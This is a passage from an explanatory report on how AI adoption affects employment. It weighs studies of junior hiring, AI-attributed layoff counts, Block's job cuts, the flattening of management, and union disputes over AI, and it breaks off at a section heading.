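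Junior separations also fell, by 1.1 per quarter, which offset about one-fourth of the fall in hiring. Promotions out of junior posts rose very slightly. Adopters also posted fewer job advertisements of all kinds from early 2023. This suggests they wanted fewer people, and makes it less likely that they adopted AI because they could not find enough juniors.

The researchers also looked at what adopters asked juniors to do. They took about 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms, had a language model match each one to tasks in O\*NET, and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT. Tasks that AI could do more easily became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior posts, compared with other firms'. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points. Advertisements for senior posts showed no such change.

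This fits the displacement effect in their model, but the evidence is fairly weak. The result for juniors is only marginally significant, and the work described in a job advertisement may differ from what the new recruit ends up doing.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

The fall began surprisingly early, in the first quarter of 2023. That was within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first advertisement for an integrator. At that rate, around 500 of the 10,433 adopters had advertised for one when junior employment across the group started to fall.

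Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. A company that believes AI will do its juniors' work in two years has a reason to stop hiring juniors now, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors started rising in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Several well-known companies said in early 2023 that they were changing their hiring because of AI.

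If this is right, juniors could lose out even where AI can't yet do their jobs. The losses might also be temporary, because firms that overestimated AI would have to start hiring again. The researchers say their data can't test the idea directly.

Another of their results suggests a more immediate effect of AI. They lined up firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement instead of by calendar year. Junior employment did not move unusually in the eight quarters before that date, but it began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A firm may have started using AI well before or after it advertised for an integrator, so these dates are approximate.

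Something other than AI could still have hurt junior workers at adopters after 2022. Many adopters are technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The researchers try to account for this by comparing firms in the same broad industry. They also looked at unexpected changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021, and found no sign that adopters responded by cutting junior staff more than other firms did. But a firm that recruits an AI integrator may differ from its competitors in ways that neither test would detect.

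### Heavy spenders on AI that hire more

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion using some of the same data. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio. They linked Revelio's employment data to the card and bill payments of 21,559 US firms that use Ramp. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI.

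The researchers then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third averaged about $34 per employee per month, and the rest about $3. To measure the effect of adoption, they compared each firm with others in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did. They did not use firms that never adopted as the main comparison, because adopters had already been growing faster than them.

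Over the 24 months after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders was on average 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms. Entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher, and the entry-level share of staff rose by about 1.1 percentage points. Most of the growth appeared at least six months after adoption. Headcount grew in sales, administration, engineering and customer service, all areas where AI is often expected to reduce jobs.

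If AI makes a small company more productive, the company may be able to offer more products, win more customers and hire more workers of every kind. This would be the scale effect that Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out of their model. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* favours this explanation and adds that recent graduates may be good at using AI.

These firms are very small, however. Heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, about 10 of them entry-level, so 12% growth means roughly one extra junior per firm. Drago's argument is about firms with more than 500 employees, and a start-up with 27 people has hardly any layers to replace.

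The firms that spent less on AI averaged 193 employees, and their results look more like those of Hosseini and Lichtinger. Neither total headcount nor entry-level headcount changed significantly at these firms. But the entry-level share of staff fell by 0.5 percentage points, and the share at manager level or above rose by 0.7 points. Both changes are small but statistically significant.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the growth at the heavy spenders. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff at the same time. Comparing such start-ups with later adopters helps only if the later adopters were not still waiting for their own funding. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from that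 of the comparison firms. When Kharazian and colleagues split the results by sector, the growth was significant only in information, which includes software and media companies.

Ramp also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells financial software to the kind of firm it studied. In its public letter, Ramp tells business owners who have seen no gains from AI to "keep at it" and advises young people to choose employers that use AI. This advice goes further than the evidence, although Ramp's commercial interest does not make the calculations wrong.

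Simon, who co-wrote the study, has also published findings that point the other way. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Simon found in 2025 that US advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023, with the steepest falls in the most exposed roles. Junior hiring can easily decline overall while a few small firms grow.

### Denmark, Sweden and Britain

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official employment records, so they could track the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots.

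By then most of the employers were encouraging staff to use chatbots. Yet adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or whole workplaces. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. According to the abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the same was true for early-career jobs, intensive chatbot users and workplaces that had invested heavily in chatbots.

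Denmark should be a good place to detect an early effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a newer version of the study, notes that Danish workers are among the fastest in the world to adopt generative AI, and that the labour market is flexible. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that AI-related tasks had become widespread, and workers said chatbots made them more productive. Employers seem to have rearranged tasks without needing fewer hours of work.

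The Danish results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before agents could do much office work. That timing can't fully explain the contrast with the United States, where the gap in ADP's records was already large in 2024. The studies also measure different things, and a survey of employees can't include graduates whom nobody hired. A drop in recruitment should reduce a workplace's total hours, unless the employer gives those hours to experienced staff. And if Danish employers cut junior hiring equally whether or not they had adopted chatbots, comparing the two groups would show no effect.

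Swedish results are closer to the American ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues used job advertisements and official registers to compare workers within the same employers. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 had risen slightly. The Swedish decline is much smaller than 19%, but it is near the bottom of the 5% to 12% range that within-firm comparisons of ADP's data now give.

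Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work on Britain by Bouke Klein Teeselink and colleagues as further evidence linking generative AI to lower junior employment. But Britain and Sweden also raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023, so a similar pattern in several countries does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

### Why comparing occupations and comparing firms can give different answers

The ADP study examines whether young people have fared worse in occupations that AI could affect. The American studies based on Revelio's data and the Danish study examine what happens at firms that actually adopt AI, or to workers who do. Their results could differ even if both approaches are accurate.

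Imagine two accounting firms, each with 100 juniors. Only one adopts AI. The table shows what a researcher would find in four situations.

| What happens | Juniors at the adopter | Juniors at the other firm | Adopter compared with the other firm | Total junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces some of the adopter's juniors | 90 | 100 | 10 points lower | down 5% |
| The adopter grows by taking its rival's clients | 110 | 75 | 35 points higher | down 7.5% |
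| Both firms hire less because of what they expect AI to do | 90 | 90 | no difference | down 10% |
| The adopter was going to grow anyway | 110 | 100 | 10 points higher | up 5% |

If the adopter takes its rival's clients, comparing the two firms makes AI seem to help junior workers, even though 15 junior jobs have disappeared. The Ramp study may reflect growth of this kind, and it could not detect job losses at competitors. If both firms hold back on hiring, the comparison shows no effect, which may partly explain the Danish result. If the adopter was going to grow anyway, the comparison wrongly attributes the jobs it added to AI.

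Comparing occupations avoids some of these problems, because it counts the jobs at both firms. It also picks up reduced hiring at firms that hold back without adopting AI. But it attributes to AI the effects of every other difference between exposed and unexposed occupations, including education and remote work. The exposure scores it relies on are also out of date.

Researchers who compare firms also have to decide what counts as adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it wants to hire someone to build AI into its work, while Ramp's researchers count a firm that spends a few hundred dollars on AI. A 2,000-person consultancy that recruits an AI engineer to automate document checks and a 20-person start-up that buys AI coding software are both adopters, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on their junior workers.

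### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test would need some firms to get AI for reasons unrelated to their plans for growth. A government or software supplier could offer AI tools and training to randomly chosen firms, then follow their hiring at each level of seniority for several years. To measure jobs lost at competitors too, it would need to choose whole local markets at random, such as every accounting firm in certain cities, and compare them with similar markets elsewhere.

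The test would also need better records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all workers at frequent intervals, with each person's age and occupation. Researchers could then see whether young people who miss out on jobs at large firms find similar work at new ones, which they can't do with ADP's fixed sample. They would also need to know when each firm adopted AI and how the firm used it. Denmark's records already come close to this, so extending the Danish study to 2025 and 2026 would be one of the most useful next steps, even without random assignment.

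It may be too late for a clean experiment, because most large employers already have some access to AI, and firms that lose the lottery could buy the tools themselves. An experiment would also miss the effect of expectations. If a bank stops recruiting graduates in 2027 because it thinks agents will do their work in 2029, it could make the same decision whether or not it wins the lottery. To detect this, researchers would have to ask employers about their plans before recruitment starts, then check later whether AI did the work the employers expected.

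## Which other jobs are companies cutting, from customer service to middle management?

Hardly anyone outside a company notices when it cancels a graduate post, but companies usually have to give a reason for laying off experienced staff. In 2026, the reason they gave was often AI.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Its economists include a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, Lichtenberg reports. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 214,218 from 2023 to November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

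Challenger, Gray & Christmas records job cuts when employers announce them and sorts them by the reason given. According to CME Group (2026), the count draws on state labour departments' data about mass layoffs. CME Group advises caution because the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. The table combines figures from CME Group, Human Resources Director and the *Challenger Report* (2025).

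| Period | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A single company may explain much of the jump in November 2026. Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, said that month that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the cuts announced in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, at 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger filed them under AI, they could be up to three quarters of the month's AI total. The people in those jobs may not leave for years,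 and some will probably retire first.

The two counts almost agree for October, at 1,265 for Challenger and about 1,200 for Goldman Sachs. But by the end of that month Challenger's running total was about 193,000, some 15,000 lower than Goldman Sachs's. Both counts start in 2023, so they must have differed in other months. For instance, one count may include all the cuts in a long-term plan when the company announces it, while the other may leave out cuts that have several causes. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the bank has not shown how it compiles its figure, so outsiders can't tell what explains the gap.

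Both totals are small compared with all US layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026, so those attributed to AI were fewer than one in a thousand. Challenger's 2026 average of about 12,900 a month would be 0.8% of October's total, and the record set in May would be 2.4%. These percentages are rough because employers may carry out an announced cut much later or not at all.

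Layoff announcements also miss the jobs that companies leave unfilled. Goldman Sachs uses a separate model to estimate AI's overall effect on employment in the industries it affects. In June 2026, the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs.

### Customer service, software, marketing and design

Goldman Sachs thinks AI is holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm* reports that in August 2026 the bank's economists found employment in call centres, software publishing, management consulting and advertising services had fallen below historical trends. At the time, they considered the effects limited to a narrow set of industries. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that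 by late October the economists saw the effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

An industry can fall below its trend while still adding jobs. If an industry with 100,000 workers slows from 3% annual job growth to 1%, after three years it will have about 103,000 workers instead of 109,000. That is nearly 6% below trend, even if no one was dismissed. The trend may be misleading if it includes years of unusually heavy hiring.

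Some companies say openly that AI has replaced customer service staff. Angelo (2026) reports in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it needed fewer people after cutting 4,000 customer support jobs as AI took over some of the work. However, in the ADP payroll records, customer service jobs fell among young workers but not among those aged 35 and over. The decline in call centres may partly reflect companies ending contracts with outside firms while keeping their own experienced staff.

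Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier. But these figures include recruiters and sales staff, and leave out the many programmers who work for banks, shops and hospitals. The payroll records show the same split by age among software developers as among customer service staff. Goldman Sachs also finds that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. For both occupations, the employment data are better evidence than the layoff announcements for Drago's claim that juniors lose out first.

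The evidence on marketing and design is thinner. The weakness in advertising services fits the fact that US firms use AI in sales and marketing more than in any other function. But an advertising agency could lose work because its clients write their own advertisements with AI, or because they have less money to spend. Many graphic designers work freelance, and a client that stops commissioning a freelancer doesn't lay anyone off or remove anyone from its payroll, so layoff counts and payroll records could understate the losses in design.

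More recently, insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026. That was the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in one month, and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, a large US insurer, cited AI as a factor in its cuts. These figures cover whole companies, so they don't show whether claims handlers, programmers or managers lost their jobs.

Fewer experienced workers may be losing jobs to AI, but those who do could suffer more than a graduate who spends longer looking for a first job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's finding that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, with job searches about five weeks longer.

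### Why middle managers may be vulnerable

Much of a middle manager's job is to ask how projects are going, summarise the answers for executives, pass decisions down and check that people have acted on them. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, says in Sharon Goldman's article *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (2026) that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. An AI system with access to a company's messages and project records could write many of the updates that managers write now, and executives could ask it questions directly.

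Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, laid off roughly 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those laid off were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. The company kept its "builders", such as engineers, and Prince said people in sales were relatively safe too. If that description is accurate, Cloudflare mainly cut people who checked and reported on others' work, whatever their rank, rather than starting with the most junior staff.

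The number of managers a company needs depends on the span of control, which is the number of people one manager supervises. If every manager supervises eight people, a company with 4,096 front-line workers needs 512 managers for the front line, 64 to manage them, 8 above those, and a chief executive, which makes 585 managers in four layers. With a span of 16, it needs 256 managers for the front line, 16 above them, and a chief executive, which makes 273 managers in three layers. Doubling the span removes a layer and more than half of the managers, without changing the number of front-line workers.

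Garicano's model of the knowledge hierarchy suggests how AI might widen the span, because the number of workers an expert can support depends on how much time their requests for help take:

span = 1 ÷ (problems per worker per day × share passed up × days per request)

If each worker meets one problem a day and passes half of them up to a manager, who spends half a day on each, the manager can supervise 1 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 4, workers. If AI helps workers solve three quarters of their problems themselves, they pass up only a quarter, and the manager can supervise 8.

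But the same workers may take on more problems. If they use AI agents to work on three a day and still pass a quarter of them to an expert, the span is 1 ÷ (3 × 0.25 × 0.5), or about 2.7. Each expert can then support fewer people than before AI, even though the workers need help with a smaller share of their problems. The company gets far more done but needs more supervision.

AI agents may create more supervisory work, because someone has to tell them what to do and check the results. This has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Williamson thinks that managers will increasingly direct a handful of agents and review their work. But the extra supervision may not go to middle managers. A programmer can direct five agents without managing anyone, and will probably be better at spotting their mistakes than a manager who hasn't written code for years.

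Max Martina, who heads a leadership consultancy, expects AI to make management more efficient but doesn't expect its layers to disappear. Some parts of a manager's job are harder to hand over to AI, such as settling a dispute between two teams or telling someone they won't be promoted. Whether these tasks justify the present number of managers depends on how much of the week they take up.

### Have companies removed management layers?

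In a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in 2025. The share of companies that did so could be different, because many employees of one large company may have reported the same reorganisation. The figure also doesn't show how many managers companies cut, or whether AI played a part. Sharon Goldman describes the trend as far from mainstream, with the biggest changes at companies that already have advanced technology.

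Studies of employment don't show a general decline in management jobs either. In the Ramp study, managers became a slightly larger share of staff at firms that spent modestly on AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment kept growing at firms that adopted AI. Neither study counts middle managers separately, so a company could have cut them while promoting or hiring other senior people.

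An older study did link AI to flatter companies. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2023), by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, used CVs and job advertisements to follow US firms in the years before ChatGPT. As firms invested more in AI, the share of junior staff in their workforce rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell.

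This is the reverse of Drago's order. AI at the time mostly made predictions from data, such as which borrowers were likely to default, and could not draft a report or write a program. It may therefore have replaced some of managers' judgement but not juniors' work. The study shows only that investment and flattening occurred together, and firms may have made both changes as part of a wider reorganisation.

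Companies were also removing layers of management long before they used AI much. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied over 300 large US companies in the late 1980s and the 1990s. They found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and that fewer levels separated division heads from the top. A company that removes a layer in 2026 may be continuing this decades-old trend and citing AI because it is the obvious explanation.

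### Block's cut of more than 4,000 jobs

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, made one of the largest AI-related cuts of 2026. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Angelo reports that Dorsey credited the company's AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams". He said the business was strong, and gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier. He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year.

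Block had already been shrinking for two years. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* puts its staff at 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. According to Layoffcheck's *Block Layoffs*, the 2025 round abolished 80 management posts and moved another 193 managers into non-management jobs. Dorsey told staff at the time that replacing people with AI was not the reason, though Block gave AI as an explanation for job cuts a year later.

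In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of Block's staff might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks later, Block announced a cut about four times as large. Dorsey wrote that he preferred one big cut because repeated rounds damage morale, focus and trust. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he also blamed a chain of command that slowed information and wanted fewer bosses.

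Block also laid off people who were not managers, including an employee who had joined only weeks before and worked on Goose, the company's own software for building AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that by mid-March the company had rehired about four people in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said Block's leadership had attributed the layoff to a clerical error. AI taking over routine work does not easily explain why Block cut someone who builds AI tools, and the error suggests that the company chose at least some names in a hurry.

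Investors welcomed the layoffs, sending Block's shares up more than 24% in after-hours trading (TechSpot, 2026). The shares were still up nearly 18% the next day. Dismissed staff received 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

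Block continued to grow with far fewer people. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, close to the 24% growth it had reported before cutting 40% of its staff. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) adds that spending on product development fell by 11% and presents this as a sign that AI is filling the gap. But we would also expect steady growth if many of those employees had not been needed.

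Block's adjusted operating income rose much faster than its sales, nearly doubling to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the increase of about $440 million almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, but the layoffs probably helped more than that suggests. Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which is about half of the increase. These savings show only that the company could manage without those employees, not how much of their work AI took over.

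On 4 November, the day after it published these results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, so Dorsey's single decisive cut was not the last one. An internal notice named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. Block did not disclose how many people were affected. The notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name. These departments are closer than the software team behind Goose to the usual idea of work that AI can automate.

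### Do companies blame AI for other cuts?

Dorsey acknowledged that the February layoffs were partly a response to overhiring during the pandemic. Oxford Economics, a research firm, had concluded in January that past overhiring was the real cause of many layoffs that chief executives linked to AI. Chief executives may prefer to cite AI because doing so sounds like planning for the future rather than correcting a mistake. Dorsey also had a commercial interest in that explanation by the autumn, when Block began selling its internal AI tools to other companies through a platform called Builderlab.

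Investors no longer reliably reward companies for presenting layoffs as automation or restructuring. Goldman Sachs found that shares now fall by about 2% on average after such layoffs (Particle.news, *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*). The companies making these cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industry, and their investment, debt and interest costs were growing faster. This suggests they needed to save money regardless of what AI could do.

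Some of that money goes to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the monthly count, has said that the money for the jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the people in them. If a company dismisses 100 marketing staff to pay for data centres, it can truthfully give AI as the reason, even though no AI system does their work. Challenger's figures would count those cuts in the same way as cuts at a call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot.

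The yearly totals give the sceptics some support. Layoffs attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. This might mean that companies relabelled cuts they would have made anyway. However, more than half of the overall fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025, so we can't infer much about private companies from the total. The monthly swings are stronger evidence for the sceptics. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May and 1,265 in October, although AI did not become far less useful between those months.

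Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, says there is no sign in the labour data of AI replacing workers en masse. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), she argues that many AI projects fail because companies start by asking what they can automate, without identifying a problem to solve. One test is whether a company can name the tasks that AI has taken over. Salesforce could point to customer support, while Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 depends on what it expects AI to do later.

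Some companies that turned to AI have since gone back to hiring or promoting people. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting customer service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as expected. In some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

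These reversals count against the idea that AI is always an excuse. If Klarna had simply employed too many people, it would not have needed to recruit more. It seems to have wrongly believed that the chatbot could do the job. Companies may also have made the early cuts in junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

The official reasons for layoffs can also hide AI's role. Block's notice in November would not count as an AI layoff under Goldman Sachs's rule, because it mentioned only "better tools". Companies may leave out AI to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with staff. Fortune (2026) reports that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings by 12% over a year, against 8% for all companies, which suggests that announced layoffs do not show AI's full effect. These companies may have had other reasons to cut back too, but their larger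 drop in openings is harder to dismiss as public relations than a press release.

The layoffs may also come later than the technology that makes them possible. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for economic downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Drago expects companies to do the same with AI. In that case both explanations would be partly true, since companies would cut the jobs when sales were weak, and whether they later refilled them would depend on AI.

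## How does power inside an organisation affect whose job is automated?

AI may be able to do part of the work of a junior analyst, a department head and a chief executive, but the people who decide whose work it takes over seldom choose their own. If this is generally true, workers lose their jobs partly because AI can do the work and partly because they are in a weak position to object.

### Who decides what to automate

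A decision right is the authority to make a particular decision, such as how to spend a department's budget or which posts to fill. In a large company, shareholders elect a board, the board appoints executives, and the executives leave many decisions about staff to managers. Junior workers usually have no say. Newsroom leaders, for example, often impose decisions about AI on their staff, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism.

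Managers don't always want what shareholders want. Suppose a department head can afford one of two AI systems. The first plans work and tracks progress, and would replace the head and a deputy, saving $350,000 a year. The second drafts reports and would replace four juniors, saving $240,000. The shareholders would be $110,000 a year better off with the first, but the head writes the proposal and will probably argue that planning needs human judgement. The shareholders can't easily check this, because the head knows the department's work much better than they do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for others has different interests and better information.

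Owners can work around the problem by paying managers partly in shares, hiring consultants to look for savings, or having the chief executive decide which posts to cut. A department head has little protection against a decision made higher up, and chief executives made some of the recent cuts to middle management themselves. So if the argument is right, people below the decision-maker are at risk, whether or not they are juniors. Managers may even protect their juniors, because running a large team often brings higher pay and status.

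There is little direct evidence on how much these motives affect the use of AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project that runs until 2028, calls the question of who gets a say over new technology inside firms "largely unstudied".

### Why people not yet hired have the least power

Companies have a good reason to leave posts empty rather than dismiss people. A graduate they might have hired next year has no contract to enforce, no right to severance pay, and no union or colleagues to object, and probably never knew the post might exist. This incentive could help explain why the AI adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied cut junior hiring. It would also produce the order Drago predicts even if junior work were no easier to automate than senior work.

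Protecting existing staff from dismissal doesn't protect job applicants from competition with AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with 250 positions, in which AI workers costing 70% of the human wage compete with people for openings. The arrival of AI reduced human employment by 12.2 workers. When the simulation made dismissals too expensive for any firm to carry out, human employment still fell by 5.0, because AI filled openings that people would otherwise have filled. Preventing all dismissals therefore avoided only about three fifths of the losses. That share depends on the simulation's assumptions, including the price of AI.

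Strict dismissal laws can also make employers more cautious about hiring. The University of Marburg's *Labor Market Rigidity and Employment* (2026) describes a study of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under stricter laws, firms changed their staff numbers less when their output rose or fell, but they employed fewer people overall. The laws give people with jobs more security, but they may make it harder for some job seekers to find work.

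### The case that well-paid workers are more at risk

Owners have a financial reason to start with expensive workers rather than those with little power. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) argues that automation targets workers who earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or employers paying extra to motivate their staff. High pay for scarce skills or dangerous work does not count as a rent.

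In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than the worker costs:

base wage × rent factor ÷ worker's productivity ≥ machine's cost per unit of output

The base wage is what the worker could earn in a job that pays no rent. A rent factor of 1.35 means the job pays 35% more than the base wage.

Suppose two equally productive clerks could each earn $40,000 a year elsewhere. One is paid $40,000, while the other is paid $54,000 because a union negotiated higher pay. An AI system that costs $48,000 a year could do either job. The first employer keeps its clerk, because AI would cost $8,000 more. The second replaces its clerk and saves $6,000.

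If the second clerk finds another job at $40,000, they lose $14,000 a year, $8,000 more than the employer saves. The economy is worse off too, because the employer spends $48,000 on AI to free up a worker whose labour is worth only $40,000 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of well-paid jobs rent dissipation.

By one estimate from US data for 1980 to 2016, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere. The loss of this extra pay, which economists call rent, accounts for about a fifth of the relative wage decline among the groups most exposed to automation. Automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between demographic groups, with lost rents contributing 10 percentage points. Its cost savings raised productivity by 3%, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled out 60% to 90% of that gain.

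The pattern of wage losses supports their explanation. Within detailed demographic groups, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. People near the bottom had little or no rent to lose.

These results count against the claim that the weakest workers always lose their jobs first. Union members have more power than most employees, but their higher pay gives employers a stronger motive to automate their work. However, the data end before companies began using language models, and automation in those decades mainly affected people without degrees. We also can't infer from rents whether juniors or seniors are more at risk. A first-year banker may earn far more than any other employer would offer, while a senior engineer's high salary may just reflect scarce skills.

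The model also assumes that firms choose the cheapest way to do each task, so managers cannot protect their own jobs. In practice, managers could act on both motives, refusing to propose cuts to management but still saving money by automating the jobs of the best-paid clerks first.

The cost of dismissal can also change who bears the loss. If dismissing the clerk on $54,000 would cost $30,000 in severance pay and legal fees, an employer saving $6,000 a year would need five years to recover the money. It might wait until the clerk retired before installing the AI system. The union would then have protected its member's job, and the loss would fall on whoever would have been hired next.

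### Union agreements and disputes over AI

*From Resistance to Collaboration*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, reports that unionisation reduced AI investment at US public companies, especially where workers felt their jobs were insecure. But unions could also increase the value companies gained from AI, most clearly where staff were closely involved and felt secure in their jobs. This suggests that unions can influence how a company uses AI as well as how much it invests.

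In early 2025, journalists at ABC News, a US broadcaster, ratified a three-year contract that bars the company from laying off current employees because of generative AI. ABC must also give notice before bringing AI into newsroom work, negotiate over its effects, and discuss its use with the union twice a year, CJR reports. The layoff protection covers only current employees, so it does not stop ABC from hiring fewer journalists because of AI.

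At Politico, a US political news company, the journalists' contract required management to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that could affect their duties, and to keep people in charge of checking the results. Management then launched two tools without meeting these conditions. One wrote live summaries of political events, and the other produced policy reports for subscribers without any editor reviewing them.

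The union filed complaints in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. In 2026, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union won because its contract set enforceable conditions, and the tools' factual errors strengthened its case.

Australia's Commonwealth Bank also backed down over AI, but only temporarily. In July 2025 it announced that an AI voice bot that answers telephone calls would replace 45 customer service jobs. After a dispute with the union, the bank said it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary and apologised to the staff. Information Age reports that they could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with redundancy pay.

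In the first dispute, the bank conceded that it still needed those 45 jobs, but it did not give up the right to automate others. In February 2026 it cut about 300 jobs as part of a wider push to adopt AI, and in April the union said another 119 would go (Preston, 2026, *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push*). The union is now trying to get safeguards against AI-driven job cuts into the bank's next employment agreement.

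Few unions have secured such terms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a survey of European service-sector unions in which 20% reported a collective agreement covering AI, and 42% were discussing or negotiating an agreement or related issues. An agreement may give a union only the right to be told about a new system, which is much weaker than a ban on layoffs.

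### When complaints encourage automation

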